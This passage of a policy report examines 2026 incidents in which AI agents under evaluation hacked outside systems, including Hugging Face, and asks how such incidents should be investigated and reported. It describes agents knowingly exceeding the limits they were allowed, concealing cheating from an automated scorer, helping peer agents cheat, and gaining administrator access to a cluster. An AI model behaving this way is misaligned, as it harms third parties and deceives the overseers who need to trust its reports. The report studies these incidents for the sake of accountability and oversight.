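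Others think the agents were misaligned whatever task they were given, because they knowingly crossed limits and tried to hide it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the test. Liu reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating.

The evidence settles some of the factual parts of this dispute. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified weakness, so they did not simply do what OpenAI had asked. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked show agents recognising that the attack was out of bounds, which a dog in a park would not do. Klonick wrote her article in July, before those findings were public. Painter was right about the concealment, but senators may not have realised that it was aimed mostly at an automated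 scorer and only rarely at people.

The evidence also supports those who blame OpenAI. OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking for the test, and its staff had missed or misread several warnings. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes a Georgetown researcher who said the AI did the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Even if the AI acted alone, people may have failed by being careless with it.

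It is less clear whether the agents were only pursuing their assigned tasks. Some took risks that could benefit only other agents. One still had a very large budget but agreed, after others urged it to, to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 21 were partly motivated by helping their peers. This was not part of any task, but a researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Helping other agents cheat goes beyond an agent's own task, but it is still far from seeking power.

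The rest of the dispute is about the word "rogue". Buckley takes it to imply that the models had developed an agenda of their own, and there is no good evidence that they had. Hobbhahn accepts the word only to mean that the agents' behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, which it plainly did. The two positions can be close, as comments by Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, show. In *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, Mogull (2026) wrote that the AI had acted to achieve its objective and had not turned on us. Yet SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* quotes him calling the incident "a textbook alignment failure". The agents were misaligned because they used means that OpenAI did not want, even if they were pursuing the objective they had been given.

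Word choice can still influence the remedy. Klonick worries that talk of rogue AI will lead Congress to require kill switches when it should require independent audits, security standards for internal tests and clear liability. Her proposals make sense whichever side is right, but better containment would not change a model's tendency to look for ways around limits it recognises.

### Would catching an AI persuade its developer to stop?

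In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, predicted that catching an AI trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. People who already feared misalignment would be alarmed, but sceptical colleagues could dismiss the attempt as one more odd thing an AI had done. Stopping would also be expensive for a company that relied on the model.

The events at OpenAI between 5 and 7 July come closest to testing Shlegeris's prediction. The company paused some evaluations after finding agents in control of an internal server, but approved a restart within about two days. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the agents were not trying to gain lasting freedom and OpenAI did not yet understand what they had been doing.

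OpenAI did more once it knew about Hugging Face. By 30 July, according to Alston & Bird, it had decommissioned the unreleased research model and restricted researchers' access to it. But OpenAI gave up no sales by withdrawing that model, because it was never meant to become a product. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, was still available to the public in late August. Keeping it on sale was defensible, because OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's protections against hacking only for the tests. In September, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

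Some employees spoke publicly about the danger. Zvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI as saying that if the attack did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, "I don't know what will". This shows that an insider took the attack seriously, but it would be stronger evidence against Shlegeris's prediction if someone who had dismissed the risk changed their mind.

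Politicians responded quickly, but several of their responses continued earlier work. The day after OpenAI's confession, two members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. They had probably started writing it before the confession, and Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* notes that one of the sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced another bill on AI incidents the month before. The government was also already restricting models. Klonick reports that in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

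The letters from Congress are more clearly reactions to the attacks. In August, 51 members signed two letters asking how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped and hacked others (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators made separate demands for information in September (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's confession, and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Reuters, 2026) says that "new, disturbing evidence" prompted the inquiry, so later disclosures can prompt action that a first announcement does not.

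A House bill reported in September deals with attribution. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of its sponsors wants companies to be able to identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The proposed standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

Alarm about the attack did not lead senators to agree on slowing down. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters had a similar worry. Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. All three had evidence of the attack, but they disagreed about what China would do, which could not be determined from OpenAI's logs.

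Polls do not show that the attack changed public opinion. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Semafor reports from the same survey that nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. But Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already found attitudes worsening in March, before the attack. Concern about jobs may explain much of the change, since nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. No pollster appears to have asked the same questions shortly before and after the attack, which would be needed to isolate its effect.

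## Who should investigate, and with what access

The developer of a suspect AI usually holds the best evidence of what the AI did, but the developer also has a lot to lose if the AI turns out to be misaligned. If hackers broke in, a contractor misconfigured a test or somebody left a network route open, the developer can fix the problem and keep selling the model. A misaligned model is harder to fix, and customers may wonder what else it will do.

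Anthropic first explained its capture-the-flag incidents as mainly operational failures, which was also the more convenient explanation for the company. It later corrected this explanation with its own experiments, so the episode is not evidence of bad faith, but the public could not check the first version. Anthropic had also said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for, and that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without them. A week later, Anthropic published the transcript of the incident it found most worrying.

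Anyone who ordered an attack may prefer to blame an AI. A developer whose employee gave the order would have a particular reason to do so, because the order would give prosecutors the proof of intent they otherwise lack. Even a victim may find it less embarrassing to say that a highly capable AI breached its systems than to admit that the attacker got in with an old password. Since hardly anyone who holds evidence is neutral, an outside investigator needs records from several parties and some way to obtain the records they would rather withhold.

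### Models from aviation and cybersecurity

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents and some serious accidents on railways, roads, water and pipelines. It can enter a crash site, take wreckage for testing and demand documents and testimony by subpoena, a legally binding order. An airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the board takes charge of them. The board publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules.

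Companies with a stake in the result take part in air accident investigations. Under the NTSB's party system, the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union can send technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. These parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but the board decides the cause. Researchers at RAND warned in 1999 that this arrangement was vulnerable when a company faced large claims for damages. An AI developer would be in much the same position as an aircraft manufacturer. Outsiders could not make sense of its logs quickly without its engineers, but those engineers should not decide which logs matter.

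Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although the people suing can use its investigators' factual reports. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide a mistake. The same rule would suit investigations of AI attacks, because investigators can work out why a model attacked without deciding who should pay damages.

The way the NTSB handles possible crimes would be harder to copy. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI spent more than a year looking for evidence of a bomb or missile while the board ran its own investigation. The board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. Congress later made the FBI the lead investigator in cases where the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, thinks an accident may have been an intentional crime, though the board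 can still continue its own investigation.

Almost every attack by an AI looks like an intentional crime until somebody reads the agent's prompts. If the police led whenever an attack looked like an intentional crime, they would lead nearly every case at first. That may be right, since most such attacks probably are crimes, but the technical investigators would need a firm right to copy the transcripts and preserve the model while the police are in charge.

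The closest equivalent in computer security was the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 under an executive order. Its members were government officials and security experts from private companies. It had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate.

Even so, the board could pressure a powerful company into correcting its public account. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they had obtained the key, then told the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate. It did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. In its report the next month, the board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable.

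In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of other advisory committees at the Department of Homeland Security. The board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. A future body investigating AI incidents would need a basis in law, so that a department could not end an inquiry by dismissing everyone on it.

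Both boards are American, but an AI run in one country can attack computers in another, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. In 2017, RAND researchers proposed an international consortium to attribute major cyberattacks. Technical experts and academics from many countries would investigate at a victim's request and publish their evidence and methods. The researchers wanted to exclude formal representatives of states, because governments often accuse each other using secret evidence that nobody else can check. Such a consortium could work well from a victim's logs, but it could not force a developer to share its own logs.

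### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack with none of the NTSB's legal powers. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and began work on its premises that evening. OpenAI first allowed them two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data they had. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

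OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies.

The dates also affected evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computer cluster that ran it, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that they did, but could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

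Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had already published as a model for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair and the answer was useful, because impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but the question also directed attention to a test that OpenAI had not written. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI controlled.

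These terms had the least effect on the finding that OpenAI's models had acted without a person's order, because the investigators had the agents' prompts and transcripts. The search for a cause was much more limited. The investigators could not study the training, and they could not run the unreleased model that powered nearly all the agents because OpenAI had encrypted it.

OpenAI also used its right to redact the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word, so the public version paraphrases some of the others.

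Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement mainly by comparing it with having no outside inquiry. OpenAI gave them access during its own investigation, provided transcripts it said were unredacted, and answered their questions openly. They hope other companies will do the same. They admit that worry about discouraging those companies affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

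That admission is to their credit, but it supports the objection that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill are not fully independent. Critics also thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and they objected that OpenAI could advertise an independent inquiry while controlling its limits. The inquiry was much better than a company's account alone, and its findings deserve trust on the questions it could examine, but it was not equivalent to an NTSB investigation.

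### Wider access and three dismissals

Anthropic's agreement with METR over the four capture-the-flag incidents is broader. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

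In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would also get access similar to an employee's, to assess the company's risks more generally. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in set categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

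METR's published reviews show how much the terms of access can vary, even at one company. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an older agreement and saw only Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data.

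| Date in 2026 | Company | Its power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | OpenAI | Could redact any non-public information |
| 15 October (new terms announced) | Anthropic | Can require redactions in set categories, with no veto |
| 20 October | Anthropic | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November | Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

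The November review came out three weeks after Anthropic announced the narrower categories but still allowed the broader kind of redaction, perhaps because the work began under earlier terms. The terms printed on each report are therefore a more reliable guide than a company's general announcement.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

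The objection about authority is stronger than the one about closeness. Closeness did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic in its November review. METR found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, so the comparison does not answer the objection about authority.

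An investigator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

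Korbak says OpenAI explained the dismissal orally, citing the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruitment and did not remove when asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

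The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot discuss. Whatever the reasons were, the dispute could harm later investigations, because employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. The three also wrote in a joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Written permission to share confidential information, like that in Anthropic's agreement, would remove some of the doubt about what employees may say.

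A government body that runs its own tests doesn't need an invitation to investigate them. The UK's AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI already had the transcripts and published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October it published an independent investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so readers could compare the two. But AISI also had a conflict of interest. It had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since ended, and it might have preferred to blame the model more than the test.

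### What developers must report

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly depend on harm, so a failed attack can easily fall outside them. The table gives the rules as adopted, so anyone who has to meet a deadline should check the current text for amendments.

| Rule | Status when adopted | Deadline | Does a failed attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties for the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually not |
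| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in narrow cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably only in narrow cases |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and gives developers five days to report one. The attack on Hugging Face might well qualify as such a breach, but a blocked SQL injection almost certainly would not. An attack by an unreleased model might also fall outside the Act, which mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market.

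The code comes closest to imposing a duty to preserve evidence. Companies that sign it agree to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. This helps only if they recognise an incident as serious before the relevant logs disappear.

California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It also covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. Even without physical harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to produce such deception.

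A developer could dispute nearly every part of that category after an attack like the one in July. ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and a company might reasonably conclude that this was not deceiving the developer. A lone agent that only tried a leaked password and failed would fall outside the category.

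New York's law gives developers less time to report incidents than California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That requirement could have covered some failed attacks. Legislators and the governor later agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

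Deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident also reward slow detection. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's breach of the Australian health data portal. If a rule like California's had applied, a report would not have been due until 26 August, which was still two weeks before the Australian government heard of the breach.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, companies made a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to appoint auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January. An auditor might notice that a company deletes its logs too soon. But checking procedures is different from investigating a particular attack, and a company could pass an audit without anyone re-examining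 a suspicious transcript.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on ordering dangerous systems to shut down, has an exception for testing. Developers need to be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment. But if the exception also protected tests whose agents had reached other people's computers, the Act would not cover the best-documented cases of 2026, nearly all of which began as tests. It would be better for the exception to end as soon as an agent tries to act on a system outside the sandbox.

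A reporting rule for failed attacks could follow the one in aviation. Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain dangerous events, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. A developer could likewise send a short confidential report whenever its agent tried to break into an outside system without being asked. The developer could also preserve the transcript and the model until an investigator replied.

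A duty to report incidents would have to be narrow. Anthropic searched its own records and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, but only four incidents proved serious. Reporting every sign of internet access would give an agency more reports than it could handle. Limiting the duty to attempted break-ins would produce far fewer, though nobody yet knows how many.

### The access an investigator needs

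The best investigator would probably be a public body with the power to demand records, because it would not need the developer's invitation. It could hire specialists such as METR for their technical knowledge, and let the developer take part as an aircraft manufacturer does in a crash investigation. Whoever investigates, four kinds of access matter most.

| Access | What it helps to establish | A limited form that may be enough |
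|---|---|---|
| Logs, including prompts and reasoning | What acted and whether a person directed it | Searching them on the developer's premises |
| The model's weights | Why the model attacked | Running experiments on a sealed machine without copying the weights |
| Staff | What people ordered, knew or overlooked | Private interviews, with protection against dismissal |
| Victims' data | Whether the developer's records are true and complete | Times, addresses and commands, without customers' information |

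Investigators should run their own searches of the logs, since the logs OpenAI first selected for METR left out most of the relevant activity. They also need logs from after the attack and from before it, when the model may have tried something similar and failed.

Developers have given outsiders access to unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Those were ordinary assessments, and a company may be more cautious about giving access to a model that has just attacked somebody. But it could restore an encrypted model on a machine with no outside connection and use it only for the investigators' experiments.

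Developers' first objection is that some of this information must stay secret. Anthropic says that publishing certain safety evidence would help attackers or reveal commercial details, such as how much computing power it uses. It says it therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. These concerns are a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold evidence from investigators. Similarly, the NTSB may not release cockpit sound recordings but can publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

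Cotra (2026), one of the three people who investigated OpenAI, is less comfortable with conclusions drawn from hidden evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. People can rely on an accountant's signature because other accountants would apply much the same rules. Investigators of an AI's motives might not even agree on which experiments to run, so other researchers need to see enough of the evidence to challenge their conclusions. At a minimum, a report should state what evidence the company removed and whether any conclusion depends on it.

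Security is a more serious concern. Everyone who holds a copy of a dangerous model or its attack methods becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

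Investigators should examine the evidence inside the company. OpenAI arranged this in August, and Anthropic now does so with company laptops. The developer still controls the machines, so an investigator should also keep cryptographic fingerprints of the logs outside the company to detect any later change. Model weights should leave the company only if the developer is suspected of tampering with them.

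The last objection is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. After a break-in, American companies often hire security experts through a law firm, hoping to keep the experts' report out of court. A company that showed the report to an outside investigator might lose that protection, so its lawyers may advise it to share nothing.

Privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, but it does not cover the underlying facts. An agent's transcript, the model's weights and an engineer's memory of an alert all exist whether or not anybody has consulted a lawyer, so a developer could disclose them and keep its legal advice private. Employees may still fear that frank answers will be used in a lawsuit. A rule like the NTSB's would help by keeping the investigators' conclusions out of claims for damages while leaving the factual record available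 to victims.
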